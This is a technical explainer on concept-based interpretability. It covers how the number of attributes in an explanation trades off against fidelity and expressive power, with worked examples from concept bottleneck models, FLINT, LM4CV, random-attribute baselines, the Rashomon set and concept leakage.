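# The trade-off between the number of attributes and expressive power in interpretable explanations

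## Explanations built from attributes, and what is traded

An attribute explanation accounts for a machine-learning model's decision through properties that a person can recognise, called *attributes*, and shows how much each one counted. Many papers say "concept" or "feature" instead of "attribute". For a photograph that a classifier labels "red-headed woodpecker", the attributes might be a red head and white patches on the wings. Researchers want such explanations because most modern image classifiers are neural networks, which compute with internal numbers that have no names. Using more attributes can reproduce more of what the model does, but people find a long explanation hard to follow, and in a very large set the attributes may stop meaning what their names suggest.

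### From input to scores to prediction

Most of these explanations have the same two-step form. A function *g* turns the input *x* into *k* scores, one for each attribute, and a rule *f* turns the scores into a prediction, *f*(*g*(*x*)). *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) uses this form for models that grade knee x-rays and identify birds. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) fits a wide range of later methods into much the same form. It treats an attribute as a function that gives every input a value from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully present).

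The rule is usually a weighted sum. Each class has a weight for each attribute; the model multiplies scores by weights, adds up the products, and picks the class with the highest total. Here is a bird classifier with three attributes and two species, with invented numbers:

| Attribute | Score in this photo | Weight for woodpecker | Contribution | Weight for cardinal | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
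| red head | 0.9 | 3 | 2.7 | 3 | 2.7 |
| white wing patch | 0.8 | 2 | 1.6 | −2 | −1.6 |
| hooked bill | 0.1 | −2 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Class score | | | 4.1 | | 1.1 |

The model predicts woodpecker, which scores 4.1 against the cardinal's 1.1, and the contribution column is the explanation. The red head makes the largest contribution, but it adds 2.7 to both species, so it does not help separate them. The wing patch does, and if someone sets its score to 0, the woodpecker drops to 2.5, the cardinal rises to 2.7, and the prediction flips. Koh and colleagues call such an edit an intervention, and the ability to make one is a large part of why they favour this design.

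In practice the scores are often negative. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) rescales each attribute to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the training images, so a negative score means that an image shows less of the attribute than usual. A negative weight times a negative score gives a positive contribution, so a missing attribute can count in favour of a class. In one of the paper's examples, "a red head" contributes most to the label "red-headed woodpecker", and the absence of "a rosy breast" also contributes.

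### Three ways to count attributes

The number of attributes in an explanation can mean three things. The *attribute set* contains every attribute the method can use, and its size is *k*. The count per class is the number of attributes on which a class has nonzero weights. The *active count* is the number of attributes used to explain one decision. In the table above, *k* is 3, the cardinal has nonzero weights on two attributes, and the active count for the woodpecker decision is 3.

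The distinction matters much more at realistic sizes than with numbers this small. A model with 300 attributes and 200 species has 60,000 weights. If training leaves only five nonzero weights per species, 1,000 remain, and each species' score is a sum of five terms. A person who asks why the model gave the woodpecker its score reads at most five attributes, and fewer if some of them score zero in that photograph. The other 295 remain available to other species, and since there are about 19.6 billion ways to choose five attributes from 300, the species need not share a list. A person has to learn all 300 names only to check the whole model.

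Real systems show the same gap between the total number of attributes and the number used for each class. Oikarinen and colleagues used 211 attributes for a benchmark of 200 bird species and 4,505 for ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. In both cases they tuned the weights so that each class kept 25 to 35 nonzero ones, so the list for a single class is about the same length even though the ImageNet set is 21 times as large.

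*VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) turned the count per class into a standard measure, the "number of effective concepts", which is the total number of nonzero weights divided by the number of classes. Its bird results also show that two very different models can both have about five attributes per class, so the measure should be reported with the size of the attribute set. An earlier method, LM4CV, gets down to five attributes per class by shrinking the entire set to five, which all 200 species must share, and it reached 3.63% accuracy. VLG-CBM keeps a larger set and gives each species about five nonzero weights of its own, and it reached 60.38%. The two methods also score their attributes differently, so the whole gap can't be attributed to set size.

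The active count can be higher or lower than the count per class. Panousis, Ienco and Marcos (2023), in *Sparse Linear Concept Discovery Models*, argue that a fixed list for each class is too rigid, since two photographs of one species may show different things, and they let the model switch attributes on or off for each image. Using the same attribute sets as Oikarinen and colleagues, they show one bird photograph with about 53 of 211 attributes active and one ImageNet photograph with about 217 of 4,505. The second figure is under 5% of the set but still more attributes than anyone will read, so the count is more informative than the percentage when the set is large. *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (2024) restricts both counts, with few weights per class and a gate that drops attributes unlikely to be present in the input.

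### Expressive power, fidelity and accuracy

*Expressive power* is the range of model behaviour that the attributes and the rule can reproduce together. The rule matters as much as the attributes. Suppose the males of a species have a red head and plain wings, the females have a plain head and barred wings, and any bird with both marks or neither belongs to another species. The attributes "red head" and "barred wings" are enough to identify the species, but no rule that compares their weighted sum with a threshold *t* can do it. The sum would have to exceed *t* for birds with exactly one mark, but not for birds with both or neither. A bird with neither mark has a sum of 0, so *t* must be at least 0. Each weight must exceed *t*, so the two together exceed 2*t*, which is at least *t*. A bird with both marks would therefore pass the threshold as well.

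One solution is a richer rule. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) ranks existing designs by how much their rules can express. A linear layer is easy to read but limited, a neural network can express far more, and a set of learned logic rules falls in between and can express more as rules are added. The other solution is to add a third attribute, "exactly one of red head and barred wings", which lets the weighted sum work again. Extra attributes can therefore partly replace a more complex rule, and vice versa, so a small *k* alone doesn't make an explanation simple.

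Kůr and colleagues separate the two ingredients mathematically. Here *C*(*x*) is the attribute representation of an input and *F*(*x*) is the output of the model being explained. Their "model completeness error" is the smallest root-mean-square gap between *F*(*x*) and η(*C*(*x*)) over all permitted rules η. It measures how much information about the model's output the attributes lack. Their "fidelity error" is the gap for the rule the explanation uses, so it can't be smaller than the completeness error. In the methods they study, that rule rebuilds the model's internal representation from the attributes and then applies the model's final stage. If that stage magnifies differences by at most a factor *L*, the fidelity error is at most *L* times the rebuilding error, so perfect rebuilding gives perfect fidelity. The theorem holds whether or not people can understand the attributes, which is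 roughly why large sets become a problem.

*Fidelity* is how closely an explanation's output matches that of the model it explains. *Accuracy* is how often a prediction matches the true label. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) computes both with the same formula, using true labels as the reference for accuracy and the model's predictions as the reference for fidelity.

A rule's accuracy and its fidelity to the model can differ widely. Suppose a model labels 80 of 100 bird photographs correctly, and an attribute rule fitted to explain it labels all 100 correctly. The rule has 100% accuracy but 80% fidelity, and on the 20 photographs the model gets wrong, it explains answers the model didn't give. Fidelity can be low even when the rule and the model are equally accurate. A rule that also labels 80 correctly, but errs on a different 20, agrees with the model on only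 60. *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box* (2020) calls this the fidelity-accuracy dilemma: wherever the model is wrong, a simpler stand-in can match the model or the truth, but not both. If the model will stay in use, a more accurate stand-in is a problem because it may hide the model's limits from the people who rely on the model.

*Evaluating Explainability* (2025) defines fidelity as agreement with the model's internal workings. This is a stricter requirement than matching the model's outputs, since two procedures can agree on every photograph for different reasons. Matching outputs is the easiest test for researchers to run.

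A common shortcut, showing only the five most important attributes of a model that uses many more, fails even this weaker test. Srivastava and colleagues deleted all but the five largest weights for each bird species and counted how many predictions changed. For the label-free model of Oikarinen and colleagues, with no limit on its weights, 49% changed. For VLG-CBM, which Srivastava and colleagues had trained to use about five attributes per species, 0.12% changed. A short list therefore does not show that a model uses few attributes, although the experiment tests such lists only indirectly, because it cuts weights per class and a displayed list usually ranks contributions for one image.

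### Attributes built in, and attributes fitted afterwards

A *concept bottleneck model* is a classifier that first predicts named attributes and then predicts the class from them alone. To make one, Koh and colleagues take an ordinary network, resize one of its layers to *k* units, and train each unit to match a human annotation such as wing colour or beak shape. Their bird model predicts the class from 112 attributes with a single linear layer. Their knee model applies a small neural network to 10 attributes that radiologists already use for grading. They train the two stages in one of three ways: separately, one after the other, or jointly.

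In this design, the explanation gives the rule the model uses to get from scores to a class, so it has perfect fidelity for that step. The step from pixels to scores remains an ordinary opaque network. Restricting the model to attributes can still reduce its accuracy. On knees, the bottleneck models did as well as the standard network or slightly better. On birds, the standard network misclassified 17.5% of photographs, the joint model 19.9%, and the other two versions about 24%. The joint model does best of the three partly because its training can adjust the attributes to help predict the species, but this can also shift them away from their intended meanings.

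The alternative, called *post-hoc* explanation, is to leave a finished model unchanged and fit attributes to it. *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) describes a common version. The method divides a photograph into segments, or a sentence into words, and records each piece as present or absent. It then hides some pieces, measures how the model's output changes, and fits a simple model to the results. Sokol and Flach point out that the choice of pieces directly controls how complex the explanation is, and that many tools use a default.

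Using attributes to explain a model that is already trained can reduce fidelity, because the model itself is unchanged and the explanation may not match it. The model may also never have learned the attributes a person has in mind. When Koh and colleagues used linear probes to predict the bird attributes from a standard network, they got 9.3% of attribute values wrong, compared with 3.1% to 3.4% for the bottleneck models.

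Post-hoc concept bottleneck models fall between the two. They keep a trained network's internal features, learn a map from those features to attributes, and train a new classifier on the attribute scores. Their explanations therefore describe the new model, not the one that supplied the features. Good accuracy doesn't show that the attribute names are right either, because the scores can carry class information beyond what the names mean, a problem called leakage. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* that random, meaningless attributes can reach competitive accuracy.

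### The trade-off from both ends

At one extreme, the explanation has a single attribute per class, such as "looks like a woodpecker". This is short but useless because it restates the answer, and Oikarinen and colleagues delete attributes too close to a class name for this reason. A handful of real attributes is better, but many species will have the same ones. At the other extreme, every internal number of the network counts as an attribute. The explanation then reproduces the model perfectly but is as hard to understand as the model itself.

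Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, describe the same tension in their survey of how researchers define the properties of explanations. As an explanation of a complicated model becomes more faithful, it approaches a copy of that model and becomes harder to understand; if it becomes too simple, its faithfulness suffers. Some methods write the bargain down explicitly. LIME, a widely used post-hoc method, looks for the explanation that minimises

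infidelity + λ × complexity,

where complexity can be the number of nonzero weights in a linear explanation. The constant λ sets how much fidelity the method will give up to save one attribute. Nothing in the mathematics says what λ should be. That depends on the reader.

The accuracy gained per extra attribute also varies along the trade-off curve. Oikarinen and colleagues expected their filters, which remove long, redundant or poorly detected attributes, to reduce accuracy slightly, because a model with more attributes is generally more powerful. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images in ten classes, switching off all the filters added 35 attributes, from 142 to 177, but raised accuracy only from 86.26% to 86.56%.

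How well readers cope with an explanation may depend on more than the number of attributes. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, call the basic units of an explanation "cognitive chunks" and list several factors that may matter. The first is form, since a chunk can be a raw measurement, a meaningful property, or a whole example, and an example contains far more than a property does. The second is the number of chunks. One study of people, cited in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026), gives an upper limit of 32 per explanation. The third is structure, because rules and hierarchies can limit how much a person must hold in mind at once. For example, the attribute "exactly one of red head and barred wings" combines two chunks into one, which shortens the sum but gives the reader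 a definition to learn. Doshi-Velez and Kim also ask how the chunks interact, for example whether more of one always pushes the prediction the same way, and how well people handle uncertainty about them.

They offer the list as hypotheses to test and expect the answer to depend on who is reading and why. A clinician at a bedside needs the reasons for one decision quickly, so the number of active attributes matters most. A scientist looking for general patterns may have days to spend and cares about the whole attribute set. Experts may even prefer a somewhat larger model if it confirms things they know.

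All of this assumes that a reader can interpret each attribute separately. According to *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), ordinary networks tend to mix attributes so much that tracing the influence of any single one on the prediction becomes intractable. *Disentanglement* means that each attribute responds to only one underlying factor in the data, such as colour or size. It might ease the trade-off, because a person could then read each attribute and its weight separately, and a decision that depends on few factors might need only a few attributes to explain.

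## What is lost when there are too few attributes

A set of *k* yes-or-no attributes can separate at most 2^*k* cases, one for each combination of answers. Three attributes can separate 8 cases and four can separate 16, so a model needs at least four to tell ten digits apart. It needs at least eight for 200 bird species. A set of the minimum size will rarely contain attributes a person would recognise. For example, four attributes can identify any digit if they spell out its binary code, but then one of them has to be "the digit is 2, 3, 6 or 7", and it is hard to name a stroke that those four digits share and the others lack.

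The size of the set also limits how short each explanation can be. If every decision uses exactly two yes-or-no attributes, a set of 4 has only 6 possible pairs, too few to give each of the ten digits its own, while a set of 25 has 300.

The counting limit doesn't apply to attributes whose scores can take any value. Suppose one attribute has score *a*, and the rule gives each digit *c* the class score *c·a* − *c*²/2. Each class score is a straight line in *a*, and the highest belongs to the digit nearest to *a*. One attribute is then enough for all ten digits, as long as the network can produce a number near 3 for every three, near 4 for every four, and so on. But that attribute only encodes which digit the image shows, so it doesn't explain the classification. In milder cases, one attribute carries several meanings because the model has to represent more concepts than it has attributes.

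### How FLINT learns its attributes

An experiment with a method called FLINT shows this. In *A Framework to Learn with Interpretation*, Parekh, Mozharovskyi and d'Alché-Buc (2020) train an image classifier, which is an ordinary deep network, together with its explanation. FLINT feeds the outputs of one or two of the classifier's later hidden layers to a small network of about three layers, which computes *k* non-negative attribute scores (the paper writes *J* for *k*). The explanation makes its own prediction from a weighted sum of these scores for each class.

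FLINT divides each attribute's contribution by the largest contribution for that image. The explanation consists of the attributes that pass a chosen cut-off, such as 0.2, and the active count is the number of these attributes.

These attributes are learned during training rather than named in advance. Training minimises the classifier's usual prediction error plus three further losses. The first, for output fidelity, grows as the explanation's class probabilities move away from the classifier's. The second, for input reconstruction, is the squared pixel error when another network reconstructs the image from the *k* scores alone. This loss is meant to tie the attributes to visible patterns. When Parekh and colleagues removed it, the explanations stayed short, but most attributes no longer responded to any consistent pattern.

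The third loss is for conciseness and diversity. It uses the entropy of a list of scores *v*,

E(*v*) = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ, where *p*ᵢ = exp(*v*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*v*ⱼ).

Entropy is low when one score stands out and high when all are similar. For four attributes with scores 5, 0, 0 and 0 it is about 0.12, and for four equal scores it is about 1.39. Training pushes down the entropy of each image's scores, so that few attributes stand out in each explanation. It also pushes up the entropy of the average scores over a batch of images, so that different images use different attributes. If four images each have a score of 5 on a different attribute, the average scores are equal and their entropy is about 1.39. If all four images have that score on the same attribute, the entropy is about 0.12. Entropy depends only on the differences between scores, so a small penalty keeps their overall size down.

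The diversity term is partly meant to stop FLINT from learning one attribute per class, which would only restate the label. But when Parekh and colleagues used the last block of layers in their deeper network, they still got attributes of this kind.

### Four attributes, eight, or about twenty-five

The classifier doesn't have to make its predictions through the attributes, so FLINT barely reduces its accuracy. Having too few attributes lowers fidelity instead. Parekh and colleagues varied only the number of attributes, *k*, on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on a subset of QuickDraw with ten kinds of doodle, including ants and lions.

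| Dataset | *k* | Reconstruction loss | Output-fidelity loss | Fidelity on test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4 | 0.058 | 0.57 | 87.4% |
| MNIST | 8 | 0.053 | 0.23 | 97.5% |
| MNIST | 25 | 0.029 | 0.16 | 98.8% |
| QuickDraw | 4 | 0.094 | 2.08 | 19.5% |
| QuickDraw | 8 | 0.079 | 1.48 | 57.6% |
| QuickDraw | 24 | 0.069 | 0.34 | 90.8% |

On MNIST, each added attribute raises fidelity by about 2.5 points between 4 and 8 attributes, but by less than 0.1 points between 8 and 25. Having too few attributes reduces fidelity much more on QuickDraw, where it can be as low as 19.5%. Random guessing among ten classes would match the classifier 10% of the time, so an explanation with 19.5% fidelity captures very little of the classifier's behavior.

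Both datasets have ten classes, so each needs at least four attributes to tell its classes apart, and the gap between 87.4% on the handwritten digits and 19.5% on the doodles must come from something else. Doodles of a cow probably vary more than handwritten sevens do, and the two classifiers are different networks. The conciseness loss may also matter, since it discourages the model from using all four attributes at once. The 19.5% is the result of this particular training procedure, and a different set of four attributes might do better.

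Explanations with fewer attributes matched the classifier less often, and their attributes were also harder to understand. To see what an attribute responds to, Parekh and colleagues start from a faint copy of an image that activates it strongly, then adjust the pixels to increase the activation, which makes the pattern stand out. With 25 attributes on MNIST, one attribute picked out vertical strokes and another diagonal ones. With four, each attribute mattered for many digits, and the pictures showed a confusing mix of patterns.

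Sharing an attribute between classes is a problem only when the patterns it responds to have nothing in common. One QuickDraw attribute responds to similar curves in dogs, where they form the ears and mouth, and in lions, where they form the mane. A reader can still learn this attribute as one pattern.

The evidence on readability is weaker than the evidence on fidelity. In a survey on QuickDraw, 20 people agreed with 77.5% of accurate descriptions of attributes and rejected 83.7% of deliberately wrong ones. The survey covered only the 24-attribute model, so the conclusion about four attributes is based on the authors' own reading of the pictures.

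A larger set of attributes did not produce long explanations. In the 25-attribute MNIST model, only 14 digit-attribute pairs have an average relevance above 0.2, which works out to 1.4 attributes per digit. At least 11 of the 25 attributes are therefore unimportant for every digit.

To choose the number of attributes, *k*, Parekh and colleagues advise first ruling out values that leave the reconstruction and output-fidelity losses high or produce attributes tied to too many classes. They then suggest estimating fidelity by cross-validation (repeatedly training on part of the data and testing on the rest) and taking the smallest *k* after which the gains drop sharply. The upper limit depends on how many attributes the user can keep track of and how much fidelity the user needs. Of the three MNIST values, 8 would seem to fit the smallest-*k* rule best, but the paper's main experiments use 25.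 One reason to go higher is that reconstruction was still poor at 8. The three QuickDraw values are too few to show where the gains drop sharply.

Harder tasks need far more attributes than the minimum needed to give each class a different combination. For photographs of 200 bird species, that minimum is eight binary attributes, but Parekh and colleagues used 180 and still got only 80% fidelity.

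### Two more curves

A single explanation can also have too few attributes, even when the method has many to choose from. *LEMON* (Barlaug, 2021) explains programs that decide whether two database records describe the same thing, such as one product listed by two shops. Its attributes are pieces of text from the records. LEMON removes pieces, or copies them into the other record, and fits a linear model to the changes in the match score. It then keeps a fixed number of pieces for each record, five by default.

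Barlaug varied the number of attributes in an explanation and measured whether the changes it pointed to flipped the program's decision, and how far its predicted changes in score were from the actual ones. With three or more attributes, neither measure changed much. With fewer than three, Barlaug reports, the explanation loses the expressive power it needs to capture the program's behaviour. He concludes that above three, the choice depends mostly on what suits the reader.

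That curve comes from one dataset of products and one matching program, and other results in the paper suggest that three or five pieces are not always enough. When two records differ in nearly every field, it takes many changes to turn a "no match" into a "match". In a few such cases, a rival method with no limit on length found the changes more often, but its explanations were longer. If single words change the score too little, LEMON groups neighbouring words into one piece and doubles the group size until the effect is large enough, so three pieces may contain many more than three words.

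The third curve again shows how accuracy depends on the size of the whole attribute set. In *Concepts from Representations*, Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026) build a post-hoc concept bottleneck model on CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. CLIP turns both images and phrases into lists of numbers in the same space. The method approximates each image's list as a weighted sum of the lists for a few attribute phrases, discards the remainder, and trains a linear classifier on the result. Average accuracy over three benchmarks, with 10, 100 and 200 classes, rises with the size of the set and nearly levels off at 300 attributes. Gong and colleagues call it already reasonable at 50.

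They also report that the number of attributes needed does not depend on the number of classes. This is plausible because the method's attributes have to rebuild CLIP's description of the image, which has the same length however many classes there are. If that description has *d* numbers, *d* independent attributes are always enough to rebuild it exactly.

The choice of attributes matters a good deal in a small set. Gong and colleagues add attributes one at a time, choosing whichever most reduces the reconstruction error. This beat random choice at every set size, most clearly in small sets, so part of the loss at 50 attributes may come from choosing badly. However, the curve measures accuracy, and random attributes can also score well on accuracy.

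### When a simple model loses nothing

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, calls it a "myth" that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. One of her examples is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but on data from Broward County, Florida, three if-then rules about age, sex and past offences had similar error rates.

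Credit scoring gives similar results. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) shows a single decision tree that matches the best complex methods on a credit dataset, with about 72% accuracy. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) recalls that Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores, built models with anywhere from 27 to 36 characteristics that did equally well on test data.

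Rudin explains this with the *Rashomon set*, which Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define as all the models of a given kind whose training loss is within θ of the lowest possible. If every complex model has a simple model close to it, and nearby models have similar losses, then any sizeable region of good complex models also contains a good simple one. A larger Rashomon set should therefore contain more simple models.

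Semenova and colleagues consider an idealised case in which the simple models are drawn at random from 100,000 complex ones. If 1% of the complex models are good, 526 simple models are enough for a 99% chance that their guarantee holds, in which case the best simple model performs nearly as well as the best complex one. If only 0.1% are good, it takes 5,156. Real simple models are not random samples, as the researchers acknowledge, so the figures only illustrate how much depends on the size of the set.

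The same paper contains evidence that models can be too simple. Semenova and colleagues allowed steadily more complex models, such as deeper decision trees, on all 52 datasets. The error of the best model fell at first and then levelled off, after which extra complexity only reduced the share of models that were good. The FLINT and bottleneck curves have much the same shape. So the disagreement is mainly about where the curve levels off, and Rudin argues that for many practical problems it does so early.

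A simple model can perform about as well as a complex one when outcomes are noisy. Two borrowers with identical records may behave differently, and no model can predict that from the records. The inputs must also be meaningful to begin with, as ages and past offences are. Rudin counts as simple not only weighted sums but also small decision trees found by modern optimisers, and additive models, which fit a separate curve to each input. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) suggests running several very different algorithms on the data. If they all perform about equally well, the Rashomon set (the models that are nearly as accurate as the best one) is probably large, and a simple model is worth looking for.

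Images mostly don't meet these conditions. Their labels contain little noise, because a photograph that shows a chair always shows a chair, and Rudin accepts that the Rashomon effect may be weaker for such problems. Individual pixels also aren't meaningful inputs, so a rule that uses only a few of them makes no sense. There is also little direct evidence from images. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) gives the first method for approximating the Rashomon set in computer vision, and reports that earlier algorithms all dealt with two-class problems on tabular data.

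For images, Rudin proposes a network that compares parts of a photograph with parts of training photographs, such as a bird's head with the head of a typical blue jay. In 2018 she reported that such networks were about as accurate as the networks they were built from. But this design simplifies only the last step, because a deep network still determines how similar two parts are.

The attribute methods support a similar, limited version of her claim. When FLINT's explanation replaces the classifier, it reaches 85.4% accuracy on QuickDraw with 24 attributes, against 85.3% for an ordinary network. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, it reaches 86.8% with 25 attributes, against 90.4%. Across eleven benchmarks, the model of Gong and colleagues comes within 0.41 points of a linear classifier on CLIP's full output. A simple rule can therefore lose little accuracy on images, provided a large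 network computes the attributes and there are dozens or hundreds of them.

Rudin's objection is about accuracy, so it helps only someone who is free to replace the model. The 24-attribute explanation on QuickDraw is as accurate as the ordinary network, yet on 9.2% of drawings its answer differs from that of the classifier it explains. A large Rashomon set makes this problem worse, because equally accurate models can reach their answers in different ways. *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) looks for bottleneck models that are all accurate but differ in how they reach their answers. For high-stakes decisions, Rudin recommends using the simple model instead of explaining the complex one.

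## Why a large set of attributes can fit anything

With enough attributes, a classifier can be accurate whatever the attributes mean. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) found this in *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, while studying a common way to build attribute models without human annotators. A language model (GPT-3 in their study) lists visual attributes that distinguish each class. CLIP turns each photograph and each attribute into a list of numbers, and the cosine of the angle between the two lists is the photograph's score on that attribute. A linear layer then learns to predict the class from the scores. An earlier system of this kind used 50 attributes per class, or 10,000 for 200 bird species.

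Yan and colleagues swapped GPT-3's attributes for nonsense: phrases of one to five words picked at random from the English vocabulary.

| Dataset | Classes | 4 nonsense phrases | 4 GPT-3 attributes | 512 nonsense phrases | 512 GPT-3 attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 200 | 2.42% | 12.98% | 64.79% | 67.64% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 31.26% | 60.30% | 92.81% | 93.67% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 10.17% | 16.13% | 77.40% | 77.55% |
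| Cars | 196 | 5.06% | 13.41% | 75.09% | 75.13% |
| ImageNet animals | 397 | 3.78% | 8.81% | 75.12% | 75.75% |

In accuracy, 512 nonsense phrases come within three points of GPT-3's attributes on birds and within one point on the other four datasets. Accuracy on birds drops only slightly with 256 nonsense phrases, but sharply with 64.

The researchers also tried meaningful but similar phrases, each made of one to three random colours and the word "wings". These did worse than random words in large sets and better in small ones. A small set needs attributes that are relevant to birds. In a large set, differences between the attributes seem to matter more, and random words differ a great deal.

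### Finding a small set that works

If most of a large set is redundant, a much smaller one might do nearly as well. Nobody can try every subset of thousands of phrases, so Yan and colleagues first learn *k* directions in CLIP's space, together with a linear layer that predicts the class from them. One loss penalises wrong predictions. A second keeps the directions close to the region where GPT-3's phrases lie, using the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point is from the centre of a cloud relative to the cloud's spread in that direction. They then replace each direction with the nearest unused phrase and train a linear layer on the scores for those phrases.

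On birds, careful selection gave 31.67% accuracy with 8 attributes, 48.55% with 16 and 60.27% with 32, while 32 GPT-3 attributes picked at random gave only 40.58%. Selection mattered much less on CIFAR-100, where 32 selected attributes gave 66.30% and 32 random ones gave 64.34%.

The bird dataset comes with 312 attributes that people defined and annotated for each photograph. A linear layer trained on those annotations reached 47.38%, about the same as with 16 learned attributes. However, the annotations are noisy yes-or-no answers, while CLIP gives the learned attributes graded scores. When CLIP also scored the 312 human attributes, accuracy rose to 52.60%, which put the 16 learned attributes only about four points behind with one-twentieth as many attributes.

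Whether people can use the 16 or 32 attributes is less clear. One phrase in the 32-attribute bird set is "Broad tail that is shorter than other pelican species", which the linear layer can use for warblers as well as pelicans. Yan and colleagues asked paid online workers to compare the four learned attributes for CIFAR-10 with 100 random sets of four from GPT-3's list. The workers judged the learned set more useful for telling the classes apart in 31.6% of votes and the random set more useful in 19.0%, and called the rest ties.

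This method, LM4CV, scored 3.63% with five attributes in tests by Srivastava and colleagues. Yan and colleagues report 24.28% with eight attributes on the same type of CLIP network. Three extra attributes seem unlikely to explain the whole difference, so the two groups probably trained the model differently.

### The random-layer theorem

The version of CLIP in these experiments describes an image with 512 numbers, and nonsense phrases perform nearly as well as meaningful ones when there are also 512 of them. Srivastava and colleagues proved a theorem that explains why the two numbers should match.

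Suppose a network represents each image as a list *z* of *d* numbers, and a linear function *f*(*z*) = *w*·*z* + *b* gives the score for some class. Now make *k* attributes, each a weighted sum of the numbers in *z*, with weights drawn from a standard normal distribution. These attributes are random mixtures and mean nothing. For each draw, take the linear rule on the *k* attributes that comes closest to *f*, and average its squared error over all draws. The theorem puts a limit on this expected error *E*(*k*):

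*E*(*k*) ≤ λ_max (1 − *k*/*d*) ‖*w*‖² when *k* < *d*, and *E*(*k*) = 0 when *k* ≥ *d*.

Here ‖*w*‖² is the sum of the squared weights in *w*, and λ_max is the variance of *z* along the direction in which it varies most. With *d* = 512, the limit is

- 0.75 λ_max ‖*w*‖² for 128 attributes,
- 0.50 λ_max ‖*w*‖² for 256 attributes,
- 0 for 512 attributes.

A linear rule on *k* attributes can reproduce any weighted sum of their *k* directions, and these sums form a flat *k*-dimensional slice of the *d*-dimensional space. The best rule uses the point in the slice nearest to *w*, and its error comes from the part of *w* perpendicular to the slice. Because the slice has a random orientation, it accounts for an average of *k*/*d* of the squared length of *w*. In three dimensions, for example, two random directions span a plane that accounts for two-thirds of the squared length of *w* on average. A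 third random direction almost certainly lies outside the plane, and the three together can reproduce any *w* exactly.

If *z* varies equally in all directions, λ_max ‖*w*‖² is the variance of the class score, and 256 random attributes miss half of it. Yan and colleagues' results with 256 attributes seem better than that, and two things may explain the gap. Real representations usually vary far more in some directions than in others, which can make the error much smaller than the limit. An error in a class score also matters only if it changes which class scores highest.

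The theorem assumes that the attributes and the rule are both linear and that the rule can use every attribute. The exact solution at *k* = *d* will generally give every attribute some weight for every class. Even a large set of attributes can fit only what a linear layer could already compute from the network's representation, so random attributes can't restore a detail that the network has lost.

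CLIP's scores nearly meet the linear assumption, because the cosine is linear in the image's list once CLIP has scaled that list to length 1. The exact result holds for any 512 phrases, provided none of their lists is a weighted sum of the others, even though phrases are not drawn from a normal distribution. Both GPT-3's attributes and nonsense phrases can meet that condition.

Limiting how many attributes each class may use weakens random attributes without making them useless. Srivastava and colleagues found that, with an average of five nonzero weights per class, random layers on a CLIP network reached 67.55% accuracy on CIFAR-10 but only 25.37% on birds and 18.04% on ImageNet. But with a network already trained on the 200 bird species, 512 random attributes reached 68.91% under the same limit, compared with 53.51% for the label-free model of Oikarinen and colleagues. That network's representation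 probably separates the species so well that even a few random mixtures of its features identify most of them.

### Leakage inside a single score

Class information can also leak into an attribute that has a meaningful name and a score that accurately measures what it names. Srivastava and colleagues credit two 2021 papers, by Margeloiu and colleagues and by Mahinpei and colleagues, with showing this leakage in concept bottleneck models whose two stages are trained jointly or one after the other.

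*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two attributes. An input belongs to class 1 if it has at least one of the attributes, and to class 0 if it has neither. The scores below are invented.

| Attribute 1 | Attribute 2 | Class | Model's score for attribute 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| absent | absent | 0 | 0.1 |
| absent | present | 1 | 0.4 |
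| present | absent | 1 | 0.9 |
| present | present | 1 | 0.9 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the score is right about attribute 1 in every row. But a rule that only checks whether this score exceeds 0.25 also gets the class right in every row, without using attribute 2. Scores of 0.1 and 0.4 both mean that attribute 1 is absent, but the rule uses the difference between them to predict the class. If a person replaces the scores with the true values, 0 and 1, the rule gets the second row wrong.

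When Parisini and colleagues trained models on this task with little weight on predicting the attributes correctly, the scores for attribute 1 followed the class more closely than they followed the attribute.

They also describe why this could be dangerous in medicine. In their example, a model recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using attributes such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not among the attributes, so training may make the tumour grade score carry some information about spread. A doctor who corrects the grade would then also change that information, and the recommendation could shift for reasons unrelated to grade.

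Parisini and colleagues propose two measures. Both use mutual information, *I*(*a*, *b*), which is how much knowing *a* reduces uncertainty about *b*, and entropy, *H*(*b*), which is the total uncertainty about *b*. *Concepts-task leakage* compares what an attribute's score ĉᵢ reveals about the class *y* with what the true attribute *c*ᵢ reveals:

CTLᵢ = max(0, [*I*(ĉᵢ, *y*) − *I*(*c*ᵢ, *y*)] / *H*(*y*)).

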